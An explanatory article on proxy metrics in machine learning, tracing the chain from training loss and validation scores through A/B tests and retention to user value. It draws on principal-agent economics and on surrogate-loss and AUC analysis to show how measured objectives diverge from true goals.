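# Proxy metrics in machine learning: why the true objective goes unmeasured, and how validation scores differ from value in production

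## From training loss to user value: the quantities involved

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal they cannot measure. Machine learning depends on such metrics because a learning algorithm fits a model to data by repeatedly adjusting the model's parameters (the numbers inside it), and each adjustment requires a score that a computer can calculate. People can seldom express their true objective, which is what they want from the finished system, as such a score.

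The owners of a subscription video service want members to be glad they subscribed, but the engineers who build its film recommender minimise a prediction error, the gap between the star rating a model predicts for a film and the rating a member gave it. They hope that a smaller error leads to better recommendations and that better recommendations make members happier, but neither step is guaranteed.

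Engineers at Netflix describe the same gap. In *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) aim for lasting enjoyment, beyond members' immediate clicks and plays. In *Deep learning for recommender systems*, Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues (2021) say that the quantity they want to optimise is subjective and hard to measure, and note that recommender models tend to optimise for clicks or plays instead. Three more quantities lie between the prediction error and the benefit to the member, making five in all.

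### Scores computed on stored data

The training loss is the function an algorithm minimises when it fits a model. A common choice for star ratings is the mean squared error. If a member gave a film four stars and the model predicts 3.5, the squared error is 0.25; if the model predicts two stars, it is 4. The algorithm averages these squared errors over all the ratings in its training data and changes the model's parameters to lower the average. The recorded rating is the label, the outcome the model learns to predict.

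A low training loss is weak evidence by itself that a model is useful. A model could store every rating in a lookup table and reach a loss of zero, yet be unable to predict ratings for films a member has not rated, which are the films the service needs to recommend. Engineers therefore fit the model on one part of the data and score it on the rest, which was not used in training. Google's *Datasets*, a lesson in the company's machine-learning course, recommends this split because success on new examples is stronger evidence of a model's fitness than success on old ones. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls it the one simple trick the field depends on.

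The validation metric is the model's score on held-out data. It is also called the offline metric, because no live user takes part. It can be the same squared error used in training, or something closer to the task, such as how high the model ranks the films that members went on to play. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's practice, Zinkevich advises splitting the training and held-out data by date. A model trained on data up to 5 January should be tested on data from 6 January onwards, because the live system will always make predictions about events later than its training data. He expects the score to be somewhat worse on the later data, but not radically worse.

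Held-out data also become less reliable with repeated use. A worked example in *Dataset splitting*, part of a University of Cambridge course handbook, has 900 items for training and 100 for testing. An existing method gets 68 per cent of the test items right and a new one gets 64, so an engineer may be tempted to change a setting and test again. A method whose real accuracy is 64 per cent has roughly a one-in-six chance of getting 69 or more of 100 items right by luck. If ten settings all had that accuracy and their scores varied independently, the chance that at least one would beat the existing method's score would be better than four in five. Engineers therefore adjust settings on a validation set and keep a separate test set, which they ideally use only once.

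### Measurements on live users

Stored data record what members did under the old recommendations. To learn what a new model changes, the service has to put it into production, where it serves real users. The standard way to do so is an A/B test, which Kohavi, Tang and Xu describe in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on online experiments. The service randomly assigns each member to the current recommender (the control) or the new one (the treatment) and keeps that member in the same group on every visit. It logs what both groups do and compares the averages. The difference estimates the treatment effect, which is how much the product change alters an outcome.

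Random assignment justifies saying that a feature causes a change in user behavior. Kohavi and colleagues imagine a subscription business in which members who use a new feature cancel at half the usual rate. The keenest members may have been the ones who found the feature, and they would have stayed anyway, so the difference doesn't show that the feature halves cancellations. When members are given the feature at random, the groups with and without it contain similar proportions of keen and indifferent members, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the feature.

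Netflix's A/B tests compare how members behave when given different experiences, and someone has to choose which behaviour to compare. Netflix describes its experiments as a way to ask members which of several experiences resonate with them, but this is a loose description because members aren't asked a question.

Teams usually choose a short-term online metric, such as hours watched over two weeks. Kohavi and colleagues want a metric that is measurable in one to two weeks, sensitive enough to show differences and predictive of long-term goals, and they call finding one the hard part. Testing is worthwhile because people judge their own ideas poorly. At Microsoft, only a third of the ideas that teams tested improved the metric they were meant to improve.

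The north star metric, which ranks above the short-term metric, is the measurable long-term outcome that an organisation treats as closest to its goal. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) gives long-term growth and revenue as examples. For a subscription service, it is usually retention, the share of members who keep paying. According to *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023), teams use a north star to align priorities, evaluate progress and decide which features to launch.

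A service can observe retention at the end of any experiment. The trouble, as Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, explains from experience at Netflix, is that most product changes move it too little to detect. The standard formula for the number of users needed in each group shows why:

n = 2(z + 0.84)²ω / τ²

Here τ is the size of the effect, ω is the variance of the outcome across users, z is the cut-off for statistical significance, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Suppose 95 per cent of members renew each month and a better recommender would raise this to 95.1 per cent. With z = 1.645, the service needs about 590,000 members in each group to detect the improvement. If the recommender raised renewals by a full percentage point, the service would need about 5,900. The effect is squared in the formula, so detecting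 one a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many members.

Even a detectable short-term effect on the north star metric can differ from the long-term effect, partly because novelty wears off and users learn (*Pareto optimal proxy metrics*).

### User value, and what each quantity costs to observe

User value is the benefit a system brings its users compared with what they would have had without it. If a member of a streaming service spends two hours watching a good film, but would otherwise have watched an equally good one elsewhere, they have gained almost nothing from the service, even though its log shows two hours of viewing.

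Steck and colleagues argue that satisfaction is closely tied to retention in a monthly subscription business, so the gain in retention can measure a recommender's value. This is a reasonable argument for choosing retention as the main metric, but retention is still not the same as satisfaction. A member who forgets to cancel counts as retained, and better films do not raise retention among members who would have stayed anyway.

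| Quantity | On the video service | Who can observe it | After how long | At what cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Error on the ratings used to fit the model | Engineers | At once, during training | Computing time |
| Validation metric | Error on held-out ratings | Engineers | Soon after training ends | Computing time, and ratings withheld from training |
| Short-term online metric | Hours watched in an A/B test | The company | One to two weeks | Live members try an unproven version |
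| North star metric | Share of members who renew | The company | A billing period or longer | Very large experiments |
| User value | What members gain over having no such service | Nobody in full; each member in part | No fixed time | No experiment measures it directly; surveys capture part of it |

Throughout the table, there is a trade-off between how quickly a quantity can be measured and how closely it reflects the goal. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Impatient Bandits*, describe this trade-off for recommender systems that learn as they run. The full outcome may take several weeks to arrive, which slows learning, while quick signals reflect the long-term goal imperfectly. The trade-off also exists within the row for short-term online metrics, where *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* reports that more sensitive metrics tend to be worse at detecting movements in the long-term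 north star.

Zinkevich bases practical advice on the same ordering. A model's first training objective should be a behaviour that engineers can observe directly and attribute to the system, such as a click on a ranked link. Next-day return visits are too indirect for training but make a good metric for A/B tests and launch decisions. He advises engineers not to try to make the model work out whether the user is happy.

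### Three kinds of proxy

Proxies can depart from the goal in different ways, and the remedy depends on which one applies. *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper by Neth, distinguishes three kinds of departure. A made-up example shows how they differ. In it, a member's benefit depends only on enjoyment of the films and ease of finding them, and enjoyment matters three times as much as ease. Recommender A scores 2 for enjoyment and 5 for ease, so its value is 3 × 2 + 5 = 11. Recommender B scores 4 and 1, so its value is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, and members are better off with it.

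A subset proxy covers only some of what matters. The service can easily log search time but not enjoyment, so it might measure only ease, in which case A wins by 5 to 1. Neth gives the example of using step count to measure health. Steps contribute to health, but so do many things a pedometer cannot record. The remedy is to measure more of what matters where possible.

A proxy can also cover everything that matters but weight it wrongly. Suppose the service finds a way to measure enjoyment as well but, not knowing how much more it matters, adds the two scores. A wins again, by 7 to 5. More measurement would not help, because the service lacks a rate of exchange between the two scores. Such rates are hard to find even for familiar business quantities. Zinkevich compares a product that has one million daily users and earns $4 million a day with a version that has two million users and earns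 $2 million. He writes that a team running either one would be unlikely to switch to the other because any change carries risk, and that no explicit ranking of all the possible combinations exists.

The remaining kind is the correlated proxy, which measures something that is not part of the goal but tends to rise and fall with it. Hours watched, for example, have no value in themselves, but people generally watch more of what they like. If recommender A fills the home page with long series, members may log more hours under A, and the worse system again scores higher. Kohavi and colleagues report that users of Microsoft's Office 365 who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel, because heavy users both run into more errors and stay longer. The correlation is real, but a team that used crashes as a proxy for loyalty would have reason to make the software crash more. A correlated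 proxy is useful only if the reason for the correlation still holds after the change the team is about to make.

One metric can be all of these at once. For example, a score built from plays, completed films and thumbs-up ratings leaves out members who never press a button, uses guessed weights, and measures behaviour that accompanies enjoyment rather than enjoyment itself.

### A chain of stand-ins

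Practitioners noticed early that these quantities form a chain. In the subtitle of the blog post *Optimizing things*, Bernhardsson (2014) calls everything "a proxy for a proxy for a proxy". The post starts with a film recommender much like the one above, whose engineers minimise mean squared error on star ratings. They release a new model with lower error, and the user metrics collapse. They turn to A/B tests but then have to decide which metric to test on, because a change might raise the share of users who return on the second day but lower the share still there in the second month.

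Bernhardsson takes shareholder value as the final goal, and says he does so to avoid a debate. His argument works just as well for user value. No one can compute how the final goal responds to a model's parameters, since it also depends on outside events and nobody can rerun history with different settings. So teams invent functions that they believe correlate with it. He says such a function should have a high correlation with the goal, independent trials, quick results, and a strong signal relative to the noise. The training objective does very well on all of these except the correlation with the goal.

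He also claims that a team can never establish that correlation. He seems to be right about the final goal, but the claim is too strong for the links below it. A company that has run many experiments has estimates of each one's effect on engagement and retention. Chou uses such estimates to infer how closely the true effects on the two move together. Engineers can likewise check whether past gains in a validation metric came with gains in A/B tests. They can't check the link between retention and user value this way, because user value isn't measured.

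Even when a gain in one metric carries over to a second, it may not carry over to a third. Zinkevich describes an engineer, Alice, who adds a feature to a model that predicts which apps people will install. The prediction loss falls, and the install rate rises in a live experiment. Then a colleague at the launch meeting points out that the number of daily active users has dropped by 5 per cent. The feature appears to have harmed the product, and the team decides not to launch it.

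## Why what is wanted cannot be observed directly

Nobody observes user value in full, and a company often cannot measure even its north star metric well enough to act on it. These problems have six causes. Collecting more of the data a service already logs fixes only one, statistical noise. The others require waiting, running experiments, asking members questions, spending money, or deciding what the service is for.

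### Late, hypothetical and noisy outcomes

Some outcomes arrive long after the decision that depends on them. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on at a day-long workshop. Typical experiments last between three days and three months, while platforms usually track their long-term outcomes by the quarter or the year. If a service bills monthly and its members' billing dates fall evenly across a 30-day month, fewer than half of them reach a renewal date during a two-week test. Adding members to the test would add more of these first renewal decisions but would not show who renews in the sixth month.

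The short-run effect can also overstate or understate the long-run effect. Sigerson and colleagues cite a badging feature at Pinterest that raised daily active users by 7 per cent at first, but by only 2.5 per cent later. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could more than double between two months and a year. These errors run in opposite directions, so no standard correction would fix both. Waiting avoids them, but after a year the service may have replaced the recommender it was testing. Companies therefore often predict the long-run outcome from early outcomes, called surrogates.

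User value is also a comparison between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, and only the first can be observed. A member who spent March with the new recommender did not also spend March with the old one. An A/B test can estimate the average difference between the two recommenders, but not the difference for each member. Suppose 80 out of 100 members renew under each recommender. The new one may have changed nobody's decision, or it may have kept 20 members who would have left and driven away 20 who would have stayed. Both possibilities produce the same renewal rates, even with a million members in each group.

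Without random assignment, even the average effect is uncertain, because keen members both watch more and stay longer. Sigerson and colleagues point to a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, in which researchers compared the measured effects with estimates from observational data. The observational estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even though the researchers tried many methods, some with rich statistical controls. More logs of the same kind would have made the estimates more precise without removing the bias.

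The benefit of having the service at all is even harder to measure, because A/B tests normally compare one version of the service with another. To estimate it, the company would have to turn away a random sample of people who wanted to subscribe, then find out how they spent their evenings instead.

Noise is the cause that more data can cure, at least in principle. The sample-size formula given earlier contains the factor 2(z + 0.84)². For a two-sided test at the usual 5 per cent significance level, z is 1.96 and the factor comes to 15.7, which analysts round to 16. For a yes-or-no outcome such as renewal, the variance is the share who renew times the share who don't. If 90 per cent of members renew and a better recommender would raise this by 0.1 percentage points, each group needs

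n ≈ 16 × (0.9 × 0.1) / 0.001² = 16 × 0.09 / 0.000001 = 1,440,000 members

The test needs 2.88 million members, split into two groups of 1.44 million. The better recommender keeps about 1,440 extra members in its group. Chance alone makes the number of renewals in two such groups differ by about 509 (one standard deviation), so the real effect is nearly three times the typical chance difference, and the test usually detects it. With 100,000 members in each group, the test would detect the improvement only about 12 per cent of the time.

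A service with tens of millions of members could run this test, but not for every idea. According to Sigerson and colleagues, platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. If each member could take part in only one test at a time, a service with 10 million members could run three tests of this size at once. Chou also points out that members assigned to one experiment are unavailable to others, and he gives retention more weight in a decision as the experiment grows.

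The problem also occurs outside subscriptions. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* compares 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system. The short-term value of the north star metric correlated most closely with its long-term value, but it was the least sensitive of the 70.

### Private, costly and unsettled outcomes

Suppose two members of a streaming service watch the same film to the end. One loved it, and the other was bored but too tired to look for something else. The service's log contains the same record for both, and more records of the same kind would not distinguish them. Only the members know whether they enjoyed the film, so the service has to ask them.

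When a record of output leaves out what employers care about, they can ask people who are able to judge it. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) describes currency traders at Citicorp who carried out orders for the bank's salespeople. Part of a trader's bonus depended on the salespeople's opinion of the timing and terms of those trades, which the salespeople were well placed to judge. Asking a service's members what they want works less well, because some never reply and what people say they want can conflict with what they choose.

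Observation can also take too much work. A 20-minute interview with each of the 2.88 million members in the retention test would take 960,000 hours. The service could interview a sample, but the estimate would be noisier. With 400 members in each group and 90 per cent of them satisfied, the smallest change a test could reliably detect would be about six percentage points, by the same formula.

Long experiments have other drawbacks, which Sigerson and colleagues say include engineering and maintenance work and the loss to members who go without a better version while the test runs. Companies therefore tend to reserve long tests for their most important changes, and teams usually stop ordinary tests early when the effects are very large, whether good or bad. As a result, the changes that get long tests are not a representative sample of all the changes a company makes.

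The remaining cause is that nobody has settled what the goal is. A parent who pays for a family account may want the children to watch less, while the children want to watch more. A member may want something easy to watch every evening but wish at the end of the year that they had seen better films. The owners have to decide whose benefit counts and over what period. They can estimate from data how much of one good they would give up to get more of another, but not what the exchange is worth. Platforms leave part of this to judgement. The workshop participants described estimated effects as one input to a launch decision, alongside costs and benefits that their metrics do not capture.

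### Hidden from one party or from everyone

Economists call it information asymmetry when one party knows something that another does not. A member's enjoyment fits this definition, because the member knows it and the company doesn't. The company can try to find out with a survey or by offering the member a choice.

In a looser sense, the term also covers information that nobody has. No member knows how they would have spent March with the old recommender, or whether they will still subscribe next year. Surveys can collect only their guesses.

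The economics of incentives covers both senses. In its standard problem, a principal, such as an employer, pays an agent, such as a worker, to act on the principal's behalf. In the classic version, the employer can't see how hard the worker tries but can see the output. This is information asymmetry in the strict sense, but the employer can at least reward the right thing. Gibbons objects that this version assumes "output" includes everything the employer cares about apart from wages. In one of his models, nobody ever observes the worker's total contribution, even though the employer eventually receives it. He makes that assumption for simplicity and considers it more realistic that the parties can judge the contribution for themselves. The simpler assumption is close to the truth for the video service, which benefits from glad members but never sees a measure of their gladness.

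### Paying for what can be measured

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995, updating a 1975 article) starts from the claim that most organisms find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or pretend to, often neglecting everything else. Gibbons picks out two causes of this folly from Kerr's article, which are that managers like simple, "objective" standards and that they overemphasise the parts of a job that are easy to see.

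Gibbons adds two cases of his own. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profits on the repairs customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary work, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992. Division managers at Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. They made earnings grow steadily by shifting shipment dates and paying early for services, at some cost to the firm.

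Such cases show that the problem happens, but not how often, and there are counterexamples. Gibbons cites a car windscreen fitting firm whose output rose after it switched from salaries to payment per windscreen. Workers tried harder, and the new terms attracted people who did well under them. He adds that not all jobs are as narrow or as easy to monitor. *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (Boettger and Greer, 1994) defends some of the organisations that Kerr criticised. An organisation with two contradictory goals may sensibly reward one while hoping for the other. So a gap between the reward and the stated goal does not prove a mistake, particularly when the goal is unsettled.

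Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, turned the problem into a mathematical model. Their example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Tests can measure basic skills but not, they assume, higher-order thinking, and a teacher has limited attention to divide between the two. If the test measures basic skills without error, the best bonus rate is

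α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more teaching of basic skills and of thinking, respectively. The ratio C₁₂ / C₂₂, which comes from the teacher's costs of effort, is the amount of thinking lessons that each extra unit of basic-skills teaching displaces. Suppose an hour of either kind of teaching is worth the same. If an extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour on thinking, the best bonus is half the value of an hour. If it displaces a full hour, the best bonus is zero, however accurate the test is. If the two kinds of teaching help each other, the ratio is negative and the best bonus is larger than B₁.

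Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a related result about a contractor who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. A fixed wage is then the best linear contract, even for a contractor who does not mind risk, because any bonus for speed would lead the contractor to spend all their effort on speed. The proof depends on the assumption that the contractor will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the owner asks.

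The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fits the theory, though it does not isolate the cause. In the electronic components industry, the difficulty of measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff instead of independent agents. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of their sales after royalties, whereas managers of company-owned restaurants typically have no explicit incentive pay. Their explanation for this difference is that a franchisee owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to protect it, but a salaried manager with a large sales bonus might neglect it.

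### How much a distorted measure costs

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by how much it distorts the worker's choices and how much risk it adds to their pay. Gibbons sets out a version without risk, in which the cost of distortion can be written as an exact formula.

A worker chooses the amounts of two actions, a₁ and a₂. The employer's benefit is f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, and measured performance is g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. The f's give the true value of each action, and the g's give its effect on the measure. Effort costs the worker ½(a₁² + a₂²). The worker receives a salary plus a bonus of b for each unit of measured performance.

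The worker does more of each action until the extra pay equals the extra cost. One more unit of the first action earns bg₁ and costs a₁, so the worker chooses a₁ = bg₁. The same reasoning gives a₂ = bg₂. Together,

a = bg

A higher bonus makes the worker do more of everything the measure covers, in fixed proportions. No bonus changes those proportions.

The surplus is the employer's benefit minus the worker's cost. Pay drops out, since it only transfers money between them. Substituting a = bg gives

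S(b) = b(f·g) − ½b²|g|²

This is largest when b = (f·g)/|g|². Putting that value back, and using the fact that f·g = |f||g| cos θ, where θ is the angle between f and g, gives

S = (f·g)² / (2|g|²) = ½|f|² cos² θ

An employer who could dictate the actions would choose a = f and obtain a surplus of |f|² − ½|f|² = ½|f|². The best contract therefore obtains a fraction cos² θ of this surplus.

Suppose both actions are equally valuable but the measure covers only the first, so that f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0). The angle is 45 degrees and the share is one half. At the best bonus, which is 1, the worker does one unit of the first action and none of the second, for a surplus of 1 − ½ = ½. One unit of each action would have given a surplus of 2 − 1 = 1. A measure that includes a worthless action can lose just as large a share. If f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), the share is again one half, because the worker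 spends effort on an action with no value.

In the earlier made-up film service, enjoyment matters three times as much as ease of finding a film, so f = (3, 1). By the formula, measuring ease alone, g = (0, 1), secures 10 per cent of the attainable surplus. Adding enjoyment and ease with equal weights, g = (1, 1), secures 80 per cent. Measuring enjoyment alone, g = (1, 0), secures 90 per cent, so in this example it is better to leave ease out than to give it the same weight as enjoyment.

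Judging a measure by its correlation with the goal, as people often do, can mislead, and Gibbons credits Baker with showing why. A division's earnings and its parent company's share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle affects both. But the earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a manager paid on earnings would still neglect the long run. Similarly, hours watched and renewals might both rise every winter, but the service couldn't infer from this whether a recommender that adds hours also adds renewals.

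Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, use Baker's angle and add risk. The best bonus becomes

b = |f||g| cos θ / (|g|² + rσ²)

where r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the measure. With f = (1, 1), g = (1, 0) and rσ² = 1, the best bonus falls from 1 to ½, and the share of the attainable surplus falls from one half to one quarter. A less noisy measure could bring the share back to one half. It could never raise it further, because the angle between f and g does not depend on how precisely anyone measures performance. More data can remove noise from a proxy, but the distortion remains.

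### From workers to models

A film recommender in training responds to its training loss much as Baker's worker responds to a bonus, although it does not dislike effort, keep secrets or bargain over pay. In plain gradient descent, the standard method, each step changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The algorithm therefore does not favor a change that would make members happier but leave the loss the same.

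Let a be the total change in the model's parameters since training began, and suppose that the measure is g·a. After k steps of gradient ascent with step size η, a = kηg. This is the same formula as the worker's response, with kη in place of the bonus rate. Longer training moves the model further in the same direction, just as a larger bonus makes the worker do more in the same proportions. The distortion can therefore occur without a selfish motive.

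The squared cosine depends on a personal cost of effort, which a machine learning model doesn't have. If engineers compare two models whose parameters have moved the same distance, one along g and the other along f, the first gains cos θ times as much as the second. With f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0), that is 71 per cent instead of 50. The angle matters here as it does in the economics, but the exact loss depends on what limits the training. Real models are also nonlinear, so f and g describe slopes at only one point, and the angle between them can change during training.

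The comparison is also weaker because employers and engineers know different things. An employer can't watch everything a worker does, but engineers can inspect every recommendation a model makes. However, they don't know f, the benefit to members of each possible change. Gibbons's employer knows f and needs it to calculate the best bonus, but no court could enforce a contract based on the worker's total contribution. Kaarbøe and Olsen explain that nobody could specify the outcome in advance, at a reasonable cost, in a form that an outsider could verify. Engineers don't need a court, and they could train the model on f directly if they knew it.

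The fixed wage is also hard to apply to machine learning. It works because people do some useful work without a bonus, whereas a model with random initial parameters and no training objective does nothing useful. A model already trained for another purpose is a closer match, because it starts with tendencies that further training may preserve or erode. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) finds that a firm that can measure profit better than social impact may do best to hire a manager biased towards impact, because it can then reward profit strongly without distorting the balance between the two. By analogy, engineers might start from a model that already favours the poorly measured goal and then train it hard on the well-measured one. However, the result concerns managers and does not establish that the method would work for models.

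Other remedies from economics do not depend on the agent's motives. Holmstrom and Milgrom advise separating tasks that are easy to measure from tasks that are not, and restricting an agent's options where performance is hard to assess. A video service could have editors choose which films are worth promoting and train its model only to rank those films. The model could not then raise hours watched by promoting films the editors had rejected.

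The economics applies fully to the people who build the recommender, who have private interests and know things their managers do not. A workshop participant in the study by Sigerson and colleagues described a team that might find that engagement at seven days had predicted engagement at 60 days in past experiments. The team could then raise the seven-day figure by sending members a notification every seven days, but the figure would no longer predict engagement at 60 days. The team could be tempted to do this even without a bonus for a good figure. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that teachers may teach to the test even when their pay does not depend on the scores, because good results can make them look talented and lead to a raise later. An engineer whose promotion depends on successful launches has a similar reason to focus on the metric.

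## The training loss and the label as stand-ins

Engineers make two substitutions before they deploy a model. They replace the mistakes they want to avoid with a loss that an algorithm can minimise, and they replace what they want to predict with a label that is already recorded. Statisticians have worked out when the first substitution is safe. No theorem guarantees that the second is safe, and a model trained on a poorly chosen label can pass every test that uses the same label.

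### Why models do not train on the share of errors

Suppose the video service wants to catch subscriptions bought with stolen cards. A model gives each payment a score, and the service treats a positive score as fraud and a negative one as legitimate. The obvious goal is to minimise the share of payments the model gets wrong. Statisticians call this share the 0–1 loss, because each wrong answer counts as 1 and each right answer as 0.

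Gradient descent can't use this loss, because a small change in the parameters usually leaves the share of errors unchanged. If an adjustment raises the score of a fraudulent payment from −1 to −0.9, the model has improved but still misses the fraud. The slope of the loss is zero, so the algorithm has no direction to move in. Other search methods don't solve the problem in general. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) note in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* that minimising the share of errors directly is computationally intractable for many kinds of model.

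Engineers therefore use a smooth substitute, such as the logistic loss. Let y be 1 for a fraudulent payment and −1 for a legitimate one, and let f(x) be the score the model gives to a payment with recorded details x. The product α = y × f(x), called the margin, is positive when the model is right. The logistic loss is

φ(α) = ln(1 + e^(−α))

When the score of the missed fraud rises from −1 to −0.9, this loss falls from 1.313 to 1.241, so the algorithm can detect the improvement. The slope is about −0.73 at a margin of −1 and −0.05 at a margin of 3, which means that payments the model gets wrong have the most influence on its parameters. Statisticians call a replacement of this kind a surrogate loss. (The word has a separate meaning in long-term experiments, where a surrogate is an early outcome.)

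### What the calibration theorem guarantees

A model can have a lower logistic loss than another and still make more errors. Suppose one model classifies 95 of 100 payments correctly, with a margin of 2 on each, but is badly wrong on the other five, with margins of −10. Another classifies 90 correctly, also with margins of 2, and is slightly wrong on the other ten, with margins of −0.5. The average logistic loss is 0.62 for the first model and 0.21 for the second, so an engineer who chose by loss would pick the model that makes twice as many errors.

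Bartlett and colleagues proved that this conflict disappears as the surrogate loss approaches its lowest possible value. Let R(f) be the model's error rate over all payments of the kind it will meet, and let R* be the lowest error rate that any scoring function could reach from the same recorded details. R* is usually above zero, because a stolen card and a genuine one can look identical in the data. Let Rφ(f) and Rφ* be the same two quantities for the surrogate loss. The theorem states that

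ψ(R(f) − R*) ≤ Rφ(f) − Rφ*

where ψ is a function that depends only on the choice of surrogate. For the logistic loss, ψ(θ) is at least θ²/2, which gives

R(f) − R* ≤ √(2 × (Rφ(f) − Rφ*))

If the average logistic loss is within 0.005 of its minimum, the error rate is within 10 percentage points of its own minimum. If the loss is within 0.00005 of its minimum, the error rate is within one point. As the loss approaches its minimum, the error rate approaches its own.

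The reason becomes clear from a group of payments with identical details, of which a share η are fraudulent. If the model gives them all the score s, their average loss is

ηφ(s) + (1 − η)φ(−s)

The expected logistic loss is lowest at s = ln(η / (1 − η)), which is positive exactly when η is above one half, so the score that minimises the surrogate gives the same decision as the rule that minimises errors. Bartlett and colleagues call a loss with this property classification-calibrated, and they show that the guarantee holds for exactly these losses.

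A convex (bowl-shaped) loss has the property if and only if it has a well-defined, negative slope at a margin of zero. A kink at that point can remove the property. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss that equals e^(−2α) for margins of zero or less and e^(−α) for positive margins. Like the logistic loss, it falls steadily as the margin rises. But for any group in which between one third and two thirds of payments are fraudulent, the best score is exactly zero, so within that range the score does not separate mostly fraudulent groups from mostly legitimate ones.

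The theorem assumes that engineers can choose from all possible scoring functions, but real models come from a limited family. *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency* (Zhang and Agarwal, 2020) reports that calibration can be of limited value for judging surrogates when the family is restricted. If the two models above were the only ones available, collecting more data of the same kind would never give the one with fewer errors the lower logistic loss.

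The guarantee also holds only for the same labels and data distribution. A model that satisfies it perfectly will reproduce any mistakes in the labels.

### When some errors cost more than others

An error rate counts a missed fraud and a false alarm as equally bad, though they rarely are. Caches to Caches, a robotics researcher's blog, describes a robot that learned to predict dead ends while it explored buildings. At first, its training loss penalised all mistakes equally, although searching an office for nothing wastes far less time than ignoring the only hallway that leads to the goal. The system performed well after the researchers changed the loss to account for this difference.

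Engineers can correct a fraud model in the same way. If a missed fraud costs $100 and a false alarm $10, they can multiply the loss on fraudulent payments by 100 and the loss on legitimate ones by 10. The best score then becomes ln(100η / (10 × (1 − η))), which is positive when η is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Alternatively, they can train the model with equal weights and change the threshold afterwards. *ERP-RiskBench* (2026), a study of financial-risk models, gives the general rule, which is to act when the predicted probability exceeds

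cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

This works only if the model's probabilities are accurate, meaning that about a tenth of the payments it gives a 10 per cent probability of fraud are fraudulent.

Many teams nevertheless compare models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), a validation metric that doesn't account for costs. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fraudulent payment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. It weights every such pair equally, including pairs of payments ranked too low for anyone to review.

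Suppose two of ten payments are fraudulent and staff have time to review one. Missing a fraud costs $100, and reviewing a legitimate payment costs $10. Model A ranks the frauds second and third, and model B ranks them first and seventh. Of the 16 pairs of one fraudulent and one legitimate payment, A ranks the fraud higher in 14 and B in 11, so their AUCs are 0.88 and 0.69. But staff who use A review a legitimate payment and miss both frauds, which costs $210, while staff who use B miss only one fraud, which costs $100. If they had time for three reviews, A would be the better model, at $10 against $120.

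*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) gives a larger example, using two models from its tests of AI coding agents. It imagines a team that handles a million cases a month, of which 10,000 are positive, with the same costs of $10 and $100. If the cases are payments, the counts it reports lead to these monthly losses:

| Payments reviewed | Frauds caught, AUC 0.7695 | Frauds caught, AUC 0.7471 | Loss, AUC 0.7695 | Loss, AUC 0.7471 |
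|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 5,000 | 562 | 603 | $988,180 | $983,670 |
| 20,000 | 1,351 | 1,287 | $1,051,390 | $1,058,430 |
| 100,000 | 3,714 | 3,462 | $1,591,460 | $1,619,180 |

With 5,000 reviews, the only review load in the table that saves money, the model with the higher AUC loses about $4,500 more than the other model. It loses less with 20,000 or 100,000 reviews, but at those loads the business would lose less by reviewing nothing. Reviews pay for themselves only if more than one in 11 of the reviewed payments is fraudulent, and with 20,000 reviews only about one in 15 is. *Identical Runs, Different Results* calls the example illustrative because the same held-out data was used both to select the models and to score them.

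Similar reversals occur in medicine. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) compares a model from Epic, a health-records company, with two built using XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. When only a few patients could be helped, the model with the lowest AUC outperformed Epic's by 13.1 per cent on average and by up to 22.8 per cent. When more patients could be helped, the three models performed almost equally well.

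In *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on an instant-payment system, removing either of two groups of inputs raised the AUC to 0.99 but increased losses under every policy for acting on the scores. Without one group, the share of victims' money that the system flagged or blocked in time fell from 88 to 43 per cent. When the researchers degraded the model only by adding noise, this share fell along with the AUC. The AUC was therefore a fair guide to how noisy a model was, but it did not reliably show which inputs were needed to limit losses.

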